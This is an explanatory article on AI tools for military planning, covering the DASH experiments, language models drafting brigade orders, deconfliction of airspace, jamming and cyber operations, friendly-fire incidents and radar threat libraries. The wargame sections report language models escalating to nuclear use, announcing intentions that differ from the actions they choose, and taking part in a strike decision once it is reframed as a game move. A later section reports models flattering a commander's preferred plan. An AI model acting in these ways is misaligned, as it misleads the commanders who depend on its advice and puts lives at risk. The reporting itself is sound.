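If targeting speeds up, guns will run out of ammunition sooner, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar tools for resupplying artillery. Today staff forecast what the guns will need, collect stock reports from the units, write an order and arrange transport. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Under the proposal, Maven Smart System would update a draft order as units fire and plans change, and a commander would review it and decide when to send it. Routing software would then plan the deliveries in minutes.

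Parcel companies are an imperfect model for this because, as the study acknowledges, UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under attack. An opponent who watches supply lorries take the shortest road each morning will know where to wait. Army planners may therefore do better to vary the routes unpredictably and accept a longer average journey, so an objective that counts only delivery time would give them the wrong plan.

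The study's main finding is that the biggest obstacle in both cases is access to data about America's own forces, not software. In one example, a target requires four long-range cruise missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. Unless the database includes the pilots' qualifications, the software can't determine whether they may fly the mission, and someone has to ask the squadron. A missing record could be just as serious in the three-aircraft problem. If B's crew turned out to be unqualified for station 1, the 43-minute plan would be impossible, and the best alternative would take 70 minutes.

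Most of these records exist, but in local spreadsheets, slides and notebooks. Their owners worry that others will misread the data or find mistakes in it. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered all its components to open their data to AI systems. A major defence review had called for better data sharing twenty years earlier. Since that review, the military has made good progress with intelligence and the locations of its units, but little with ammunition stocks, lorries and crew qualifications.

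### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested planning tools with the people who would use them. In its DASH experiments (short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions and that each experiment tests one small part. A 2026 experiment called MASH combined three parts.

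| Experiment | Task | Speed and volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds, 30 times more options | Accuracy on par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for humans |
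| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to a participant | No figures yet |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the first experiment measured the benefit of the new tools by having battle managers work through one scenario unaided, then similar scenarios with the tools. This order favours the tools, because people tend to improve with practice. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the two effects.

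DASH 2 tested a task much like producing Maven's ranked list of strike options, and close to the weaponeering that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave to experienced planners. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No battle manager can read 300 options during a fight, so the ranking matters more than the number. About 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A hurried user most needs to know how often the top-ranked option is valid, but the Air Force has not published that figure.

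Another account of DASH 2 sounds less favourable. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensors work in which weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

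Claude's account is compatible with the official finding, because people made mistakes too. But even when error rates are equal, the errors may not be equally easy to catch. A plan with a suitable aircraft and a reachable target but the wrong seeker for a cloudy day looks finished, and only someone who knows the weapon will see the fault. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check, and expected later versions to do better.

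### How far to trust the 97 percent

The results of DASH 3 seem to support him. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained why the gap would probably be narrower in ordinary work (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*).

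The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal, and put them under heavy time pressure. Most participants had trained for Air Force air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people, unlike the software, forgot parts of them under stress. A score of 48 percent under these conditions is weak evidence of how an experienced crew would do on a routine strike.

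The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form the software could use. Scattered and incomplete records make this work difficult in a real headquarters. The result is therefore better evidence of how planning software performs with clean data than of how it would perform with the data the military has.

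Picking the best of six company tools also inflates the score. Suppose all six had a true validity of 90 percent and evaluators checked 30 plans from each. The top score would average about 96 percent by luck alone. The Air Force hasn't published the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't calculate the real effect. It is almost certainly too small to explain a gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a buyer shouldn't expect the same tool to score 97 percent on its next test.

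Weather, the source of the known errors in DASH 2, played only a small part in DASH 3. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand, Henley writes. The high score therefore may not mean that developers had solved the earlier problem. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

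Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97 percent of the time and made independent errors, only 67 percent of plans would have no mistakes (0.97 to the 13th power). People or later checks would catch some of the mistakes, but a test of one step can't show how many would remain.

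MASH began to address this by linking tools from different companies. One identified objects of interest, another matched capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Captain Adam Sochia said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete a single tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six with the tool. Analysis of the data was still under way, so it was unclear how errors passed from one tool to the next.

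In another DASH in July 2026, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH*. Henley's longer official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, includes no accuracy figures. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Evaluators can't score plans for such problems by counting the valid ones, but they could play the plans out against a capable opponent or ask experts to rank them without knowing which ones software had written.

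### Language models on a brigade staff

While the Air Force was testing software that generates plans, the Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, decided to have people generate them. The brigade did use language models during a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, and three of its staff officers described the results for West Point's Modern War Institute.

In one case, a brigade's lead planner talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, a language model had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the Army's format. The staff also used models to extract tasks and deadlines from higher headquarters' orders, to keep timelines consistent when the plan changed, and to generate difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main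 attack broke through half an hour early. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers said was faster than most brigades manage in such exercises.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained why the staff wrote the courses of action themselves. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). But he thought AI could test courses of action that people had devised. Bell said the time saved let battalions prepare their defences 72 hours ahead, rehearse and add obstacles. The defence held against the exercise's opposing force. No similar brigade fought the same exercise without the tools, so it's impossible to say how much the models contributed.

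The models made errors even when they only wrote up human plans. The officers found wrong unit names, boundary lines in reverse order and invented names for control measures, the lines and zones used to coordinate troops. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Errors of that size can change which plan looks best, since only 27 minutes separate the two totals in the three-aircraft example. The staff caught these mistakes because section chiefs checked every output, and they had a working network that no enemy was trying to cut.

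Bell's objection applies to the tools his brigade had in early 2026, and newer models may handle terrain better. Using other software for the geometry is a more reliable remedy. *IFPV* (2026), a research system, has language-model agents draft a plan, checks it against hard limits before execution and then tests it in a simulated battle. In the developers' tests, this raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7 percent, compared with asking a language model for a plan in a single step. These gains come from simulation, where the rules of the battle are known, but they support using a separate program to check a language model's plans.

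The Army hasn't settled the matter. Its research laboratory has built COA-GPT, an experimental generator of courses of action that aims to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the laboratory has tried it in the service's largest experiment. The results of an experiment at the Army's staff college, described in Small Wars Journal, were closer to Bell's view. AI sped up the text-heavy analysis that comes before planning and made up for expertise the staff lacked, but people still had to check realism, make the graphics and make the final judgement.

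Two benchmarks are designed to measure such abilities more systematically. *MA-Bench* (2026) grades models on the opening step of American joint planning, using detailed checklists that experts derived from military doctrine. The checklists guard against rewarding a well-written plan that omits something essential. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and finds that realistic limits on deployment make the models' decisions much worse. A model that plans well in a data centre, with complete information, may do much worse on a small computer at the front.

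### Language models in wargames

A wargame, unlike a checklist, tests a plan against an opponent who reacts. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) had a language-model agent play 16 scenarios on the Chinese wargame platform MiaoSuan against ready-made computer opponents. Its win rate in each scenario, averaged over both sides, ranged from 5 to 65 percent. The agent won about 63 percent of its games against the blue opponent but only about 19 percent against the red one, which it never beat in six of the scenarios.

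The gap between red and blue probably reflects the scenarios more than the model, because one side may start with better forces or ground. A player as strong as its opponents would win about half its games after playing both sides. The agent won about 41 percent, so it was somewhat weaker than the ready-made opponents. The test dates from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. But it shows why one impressive victory is weak evidence of skill, since the same agent could win every game from one side of a scenario and none from the other.

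Other wargames put models in charge of countries during a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, over 14 simulated days. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes including the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

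In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by the political scientist Kenneth Payne, newer models led opposing states through nuclear crises. Each turn, a model predicted what its opponent would do, then announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats provoked escalation more often than submission. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew.

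No armed force is known to let a language model make such choices, and the models might act differently outside a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Another study, also summarised in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, could change a model's decision.

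That instability matters for ordinary planning too. If a model recommends the northern route, then switches to the southern route when the same question is reworded, its recommendation reflects chance more than the merits of either route. A staff can easily check for this by asking the question ten times in different words. If the answers differ, the staff has to compare the routes itself. Consistent answers could still be wrong, since the model could make the same mistake all ten times.

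The US Air Force wants AI to play both sides in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who runs the service's studies and analysis division, as saying in November 2026 that the tools it uses to explore friendly courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy. Software could then test a plan against thousands of simulated responses instead of the few that a human team has time to play. But if one model writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same options in both roles, and the plan will look safer than it is. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently. To reduce this risk, a different model or human specialists on the country in question could play the enemy.

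### Chinese command-support systems

Evidence about Chinese planning software comes mostly from purchasing records and military journals, which show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants more clearly than what it has. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives found records in which the PLA sought servers able to run the language models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The records don't establish whether the system works, or whether it would generate plans or only search documents.

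Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, has proposed more ambitious uses. In a *China Military Science* article described by Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Zhu calls for algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Other scholars writing in the same journal proposed a more modest role, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their own plans.

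Chinese official statements have long said that AI can't replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that this promise, made in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, may no longer hold. In July 2026 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology.

Chinese military writers also study the American systems closely. In October 2026, China Military Online carried a *PLA Daily* article that described Maven Smart System as generating battle plans as well as finding targets. The article also listed weaknesses, including lower accuracy under jamming and camouflage, and so much output that commanders may decide more slowly. The PLA's newspaper thus recognises risks that would apply to a similar Chinese system, though the article isn't evidence that one exists.

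*PLA Daily* has also warned that models may alter facts to suit their users' biases, Liu (2026) reported in June in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The danger is greatest when a staff asks a model to compare plans and its input reveals which one the commander prefers. Any armed force can check for this by running the comparison twice, naming a different plan as the commander's favourite each time. If the ranking changes with the favourite, the model is repeating the commander's opinion, and the staff should withhold that opinion or compare the plans without the model.

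## Keeping friendly forces out of each other's way

A plan that suits each unit can still fail if the units interfere with one another. Deconfliction means arranging operations so that friendly forces do not collide, fire on or disrupt one another. Aircraft, drones and artillery shells may cross the same airspace, a jammer may block friendly radios along with the enemy's, and one team's cyber operation may expose or break another's. Finding these conflicts is mostly arithmetic, which software does well if it has accurate positions and plans.

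### Testing two paths for a conflict

To check airspace for conflicts, software can represent each flight as a series of boxes. Each box covers the space an aircraft might occupy during a short period, plus a safety margin. Shells get boxes too, along the arc from the gun to the target, for as long as the gun is firing. Two boxes conflict only if they overlap in east–west position, north–south position, height and time.

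Suppose a drone takes off at 10:00 and follows a road at 2 km a minute, 1,500 metres up. An artillery battery plans to fire across the road from 10:04 to 10:10. With the safety margin included, its shells will cross between 11 and 13 km from the drone's starting point, at heights of 1,000 to 2,000 metres. The drone will be in that stretch from 10:05:30 to 10:06:30, so the software reports a conflict and tries some changes.

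| Change | Why it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The drone leaves five minutes later | It arrives at 10:10:30, after the firing ends | Five minutes of lost surveillance |
| The drone climbs to 2,100 metres | It passes above the shells | A less detailed view of the ground |
| The drone flies around the firing | Its path no longer crosses the shells' path | A longer flight |
| The guns keep the crossing clear of shells for one minute | The drone passes during the gap | The target gets a minute to move |

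A simple method is to sort all flights and fire missions by priority, then place them one at a time. The most important keeps its original path, and each later one must fit around those already placed. Rerouting one flight can create a new conflict, since a drone might climb into a helicopter's path, so the software must test every new path against the others. Whenever someone changes a plan, the software repeats the test for the affected paths.

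### Why staffs reserve whole blocks of airspace

Among *n* flights there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could conflict, so 40 flights make 780 pairs and 400 make 79,800. A laptop can check all of them in seconds. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need a little over two hours to check the 40 flights and more than nine days of nonstop work to check the 400. If one of the 400 then changed its route, that person would need another hour to check it against the other 399.

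Staffs avoid most of these checks by reserving airspace. Along with the daily air plan, they issue an airspace control order, which, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, sets corridors, altitudes and restricted areas. The order is ready 12 hours before the flying day starts, so parts of it may be out of date before the first take-off. In *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (DARPA, 2020), Paul Zablocky, a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called airspace control "a largely manual process" that relies on fairly static corridors and zones. He said that artillery and aircraft coordinated by voice, which often gave an enemy time to fire and move.

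Reserving a large block of airspace is safe but wasteful. Suppose a staff closes a square of 20 by 20 km for an hour so that a battery can fire. The shells need only a strip 2 km wide and 20 km long, for six minutes. That is a tenth of the area for a tenth of the time, so 99 percent of the reservation goes unused, yet other aircraft must wait or detour around the whole block.

Still, the block protects a pilot who is 3 km off course or ten minutes late with a dead radio, as long as everyone stays out of everyone else's block. Software that packs flights closely together gives up some of that protection, and it is safe only if its information is accurate and recent.

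### DARPA's ASTARTE programme

In 2020, DARPA announced ASTARTE, a programme with the Army and the Air Force to manage the crowded airspace above an Army division within range of enemy air defences. The software was meant to predict conflicts in space and time, propose fixes with a level of risk for each, and send the results to the systems each service already had. DARPA also wanted cheap sensors that could track drones, munitions and balloons, because some of these would not report their own positions.

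Three tests from 2022 and 2023 show how far the programme got. The first appears in Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction*, the second in a statement from DARPA (2023), and the third in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE*.

| Test | Set-up | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Nevada to Kansas | An Air Force laboratory sent the tracks of friendly aircraft to Army systems | Every track arrived |
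| Late 2022, Fort Leavenworth, Kansas | Army software requested routes in a simulated battle, specifying times, heights and end points | The planner returned complete routes free of conflicts, and could create complex alternatives in seconds |
| 2023, Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada | Soldiers and airmen ran a mock division airspace centre on live data from a large air exercise and on simulated data | They relied much less on older systems and said they understood the software better |

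The first test shows that data crossed from one service to another, which deconfliction requires, but it doesn't measure deconfliction itself. The second comes closest to testing the algorithm, although DARPA didn't say how many conflicts the scenario contained or whether the software missed any. To measure performance, evaluators could plant a known number of conflicts, some of them subtle, and record the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the delay that the fixes add. For comparison, a staff using the older methods would have to run the same scenario.

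The third result is hard to judge, because users who rely less on their older systems may have found a better tool but may also be less able to cope when it fails. More encouragingly, the developers changed the software to put more emphasis on showing how it generates its options, which gives users some chance of spotting a bad one.

DARPA scheduled live tests for the summer of 2023, and the Air Force squadron that hosted the Nellis experiment helped prepare a strategy for transferring ASTARTE to the two services. There is no public evidence that units use it in operations.

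The Air Force has installed KRADOS, a cloud-based planning suite meant to replace software from the 1990s, in some of its air operations centres. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco believe it is the only one of the newer Air Force tools they reviewed that runs there on live data. KRADOS helps build the daily plan, but staff also need to resolve conflicts that appear after the plan is out. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Successful Flight Operations Conducted Between Uncrewed Traffic Management System and Blue UAS* (2024) describes a three-day trial in New York State of a traffic-management system for small drones that shared data over several radio networks. The site covered 300 acres, a little over one square kilometre, which is far smaller than a division's airspace.

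### Who has to give way

As with the three support aircraft in the previous section, no calculation can determine whose delay matters more. If the fire mission ranks higher, the priority method makes the drone wait five minutes, while an optimiser that only minimises total delay would choose the one-minute gap in the shelling. That gap could be a terrible choice if the shells are protecting soldiers crossing a river, but the five-minute wait could be the worse mistake if the drone is about to lose sight of a missile launcher.

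Commanders can settle some of these questions beforehand. They might rule that medical flights never wait more than two minutes, or that software may raise or lower a surveillance drone by up to 300 metres without approval. The software then applies these rules automatically, though they may not fit a situation nobody foresaw.

Civil aviation shows when people readily accept automatic resolution of conflicts. When two airliners are on a collision course, their onboard computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Pilots follow these instructions because they have only seconds to act, the manoeuvre disrupts the flight very little, and both crews want the same thing. Small changes to drone routes often meet the same conditions. Delaying a strike or an evacuation doesn't meet them, so in those cases the software should offer options and leave the choice to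 a commander. ASTARTE's planned risk levels would help the commander choose, provided they also show who bears the risk.

### Jamming that blocks friendly radios

Radio jammers work by overpowering other transmissions (Haigh, 2026, *Cognitive RF Systems*), so they disrupt friendly receivers on the same frequency as well as enemy ones. Whether a radio link survives depends largely on how much power reaches the receiver from each transmitter, and in open air that power falls with the square of the distance.

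Suppose a soldier is listening to a 5-watt radio 5 km away while a friendly 100-watt jammer transmits on the same frequency from 10 km away.

- Ratio of transmitted power: 100 ÷ 5 = 20
- Effect of distance: (5 ÷ 10)² = 0.25
- Jamming power relative to the wanted signal: 20 × 0.25 = 5

The soldier receives five times as much power from the jammer as from the radio, so an ordinary voice link would probably fail. Moving the jammer 40 km away would cut the ratio to about 0.3, which could still disrupt the conversation. Because distance alone takes so much space, staffs also separate jammers and radios by frequency, time and antenna direction. Hills and buildings also change the result, so a realistic calculation needs a terrain map.

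American forces keep a restricted frequency list to prevent such accidents. It includes "taboo" frequencies that nobody may deliberately jam, such as distress channels, "protected" ones that friendly units need for a certain period, and "guarded" ones that the enemy uses and friendly intelligence is listening to. Jamming a guarded frequency might silence an enemy commander for ten minutes but deprive analysts of their best source, so someone with authority over both jamming and intelligence collection has to decide.

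Electromagnetic battle management software turns the list into a live map. It combines the positions, frequencies and antenna directions of friendly transmitters, estimates where their signals will reach, and warns a planner when a proposed jamming mission would block a friendly link. Doing this by hand is difficult for the same reason as in airspace, and each device adds more choices. According to Haigh, one modern transceiver has more than 1,000 adjustable settings, and decisions must be made in milliseconds or less.

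The US Army has used versions of one such program, the Electronic Warfare Planning and Management Tool, since the late 2010s. Little is public about how often its predictions are right. An exercise could test them by switching on a jammer, recording which friendly radios fail, and comparing those with the radios on the software's list of warnings.

Devices that only receive signals are the hardest to protect from friendly interference. A drone's GPS receiver, for example, transmits no signal that sensors could locate. If the drone's unit hasn't entered the receiver in the database, the software will show its frequency as clear, and the drone may go off course.

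### Cyber operations that expose one another

Two teams can also get in each other's way inside a computer network. Suppose an intelligence team has been copying messages from an enemy server for a year, and a second team, unaware of the first, shuts the server down. The first team loses its source. Even if the second team only installs a program, defenders who find it may search the whole network and discover the first team's intrusion too. Teams working in different networks can also expose each other if they share a tool, because defenders who have identified it in one network can look for it in others.

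The overlap test resembles the one for airspace, but it compares servers, accounts and tools instead of positions. Secrecy makes it harder to carry out. A pilot will normally tell an airspace controller where the aircraft is going, but an intelligence agency may refuse to tell a military team which servers it has entered. A small trusted cell can hold both lists and, when it finds an overlap, tell the two teams only that they need to talk. Exchanging scrambled versions of the lists gives internet addresses little protection if the scrambling method is an ordinary one. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, common type, so anyone could scramble them all and look for matches.

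Detecting a conflict between friendly operations doesn't resolve it. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the US military had taken down an extremist web forum in 2008 that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up as a trap to collect intelligence. The CIA had objected beforehand, but military commanders believed that militants were using the site to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq and considered it more dangerous than useful. The operation also disrupted more than 300 other servers, some in Germany and Texas. A better database might have warned of those side effects, but both sides already knew about the main conflict and disagreed about which purpose should come first.

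### When positions are missing, late or false

As an aircraft's last position report gets older, the software has to enlarge the box of airspace reserved around it. A jet flying at 250 metres a second travels 15 km in a minute, so the software is soon reserving large blocks of airspace again. Missing aircraft are a worse problem, because an aircraft that isn't in the system has no box, and the screen will show no conflict. False positions, such as those caused by an enemy's counterfeit GPS signals, put the box in the wrong place.

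Preventing friendly fire also requires identifying aircraft. Path checking can show that two known aircraft will pass too close together, but an air-defence crew has to decide whether an unfamiliar track is friendly. Crews rely partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy or its transponder may be broken. If one of 100 friendly flights returns with a faulty transponder and one enemy aircraft approaches on the same day, half of the silent tracks will be friendly.

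On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, got none and fired, as their rules allowed. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had failed and that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working alone because parts of its communications system were still in transit.

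Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, bringing the death toll to three. In a third incident, an American pilot bombed a Patriot radar after the system wrongly tracked his aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot data with data from other sensors.

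Those other causes matter at least as much in the Tornado case. The crew decided to fire, but their only picture of the airspace was wrong. More human control would have helped if the crew had also had a second source of information, such as a link to a headquarters that knew the Tornado was coming home, and practice in tracking aircraft. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

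Similar problems occurred over the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier after strikes on Yemen. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and the missile aimed at the other missed by a plane-length or two. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had also been unreliable. Commanders had reassigned jets from strikes to hunting drones and missiles, and some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser thought every friendly aircraft had landed, and the system labelled the two jets "unknown".

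The link had come back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so restoring it was not enough to correct the picture. Investigators found that the crew wrongly believed both the link and the IFF were working properly. A display showing when each system had last passed a check might have made them doubt it. Software could also compare an unknown track with the planned routes of returning flights and warn the crew of a match. This would have helped here only if someone had entered the changed plan, and even before the change, the air-defence briefing had not reached every unit. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives more weight to human causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues who would challenge a mistake) on the cruiser.

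The 2026 war with Iran has brought more such cases. US Central Command (CENTCOM) reports in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets at the start of March, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites unofficial reports that one Kuwaiti fighter, responding to drones, fired all three missiles. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

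Neither announcement gives a technical cause. Investigators would need to establish whether the friendly aircraft's position reached the people who fired and, if so, what their screens showed. If the position never reached them, better links between the forces might have prevented the mistake. If it was on the screen and they fired anyway, the fix is to change the training, the display or the rules for opening fire.

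## Identifying signals and choosing jamming responses

Friendly aircraft can identify themselves with a coded reply, but enemy radars do not, so a crew has to recognise them from their signals. This is part of electronic warfare, the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to sense, attack or protect radios, radars and navigation signals. Sensing means finding and identifying transmitters. Attack includes jamming, which drowns out radio signals or interferes with the echoes a radar receives. Protection keeps friendly devices working despite jamming, for example by changing frequency.

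Aircraft have carried signal-recognition software for decades. Researchers have worked since about 2010 on software that learns during a mission how to jam an unfamiliar signal, but there is much less public evidence that the newer software works.

### The threat library

Aircraft traditionally identify radars with a threat library, a stored catalogue of known emitters (devices that transmit) and the prepared response to each. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, calls this method a "memory game". A receiver scans known frequencies for bursts of power. It summarises each signal by features such as frequency, pulse length and pulses per second, then looks for a match in the library. Operators once did this by searching printed tables, and software later took over.

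Matching signals against a library worked because a radar's circuits largely fixed its signal. Britain's Chain Home, the first operational military radar, was wired to send 25 pulses a second in 1938. In a software-defined radar, a program sets the waveform, which is the shape and timing of the signal. The same hardware can change waveform from one pulse to the next, or transmit one that nobody has recorded. If a library lists a radar as sending 1,000 pulses a second on one frequency, and the enemy loads a program that varies the pulse rate and frequency, the entry may match only some of the pulses, or none. Software-defined radios cause the same problem for anyone trying to identify communications.

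The hardware still leaves traces in the signal. Vedula and colleagues compare a software-defined radar to a synthesiser, which can imitate any instrument but sounds slightly different from another maker's synthesiser. *BladeSEI* (2026), a public collection of recorded radar pulses, is meant to help researchers identify individual radars from such traces. It includes several recording sessions and receiver channels, because a model trained on one day's recordings from one receiver might learn that receiver's quirks instead of the radar's.

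### How long an update takes

When a new signal appears, American staffs have to collect and analyse it, revise the library or the aircraft's flight software, test the change and load it. In 2021, Vedula and colleagues asked people who did this work how long each stage took.

| Stage | Fastest | Typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | At once, or within an hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
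| Study the intelligence on its emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Revise the library | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Revise an F-16's flight software | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Test an update for an F-16 | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

By these estimates, which come from interviews rather than measurements, AI software that analysed every signal instantly would typically save only one to four days, while testing takes a year. Programmers sometimes avoid the wait by adding library entries that trick the old flight software into responding correctly, but these workarounds can make later updates harder.

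Vedula and colleagues concluded that aircraft facing the most adaptable radars need updates within seconds to minutes. Their four case studies cover technologies that would have to improve together:

- **Learning software** would interpret unfamiliar signals and adjust the response in flight.
- **Data pipelines** would record what aircraft receive and move it quickly to shared storage. Many older aircraft lack the recorders or the storage space.
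- **Software containers** would divide flight software into packages, so that developers could change and test one without retesting everything.
- **Onboard computers** would need more processing power within an aircraft's limits on space, weight and electricity.

They then imagined a NATO attack on air defences in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Under the existing process, even a finished library update could take 72 hours to load, so the force would probably fight without it. Automated library updates might take minutes, and learning software might take seconds. The comparison describes a goal, because no force had such software to test.

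The study also recommends less demanding steps in the meantime. Adaptive systems, which adjust to variations their designers foresaw, need less data than systems that learn. Learning software could first be used on support aircraft or stored recordings, where a mistake would be less dangerous than in a fighter.

### From pulses to a label

Recognising a radar takes five steps.

1. The receiver records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, strength and direction.
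2. Software sorts the pulses by source, because those from many radars arrive mixed together.
3. It measures features of each group, such as the intervals between pulses.
4. A classifier compares these features with known types and chooses a label.
5. A novelty test checks whether the signal is close enough to any known type to deserve that label.

Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700. The receiver picks up pulses at 0, 400, 1,000, 1,100, 1,800, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 microseconds. Software can list the gaps between all pairs of pulses and use the two most common, 1,000 and 700 microseconds, to separate the radars. If both radars vary their intervals, no gap stands out, and the software may merge the radars or split one of them into several.

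Frequency and pulse length may not help either. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) note in *RadarML* that modern radars can change both from one pulse to the next, along with power and modulation (the pattern imposed on the signal).

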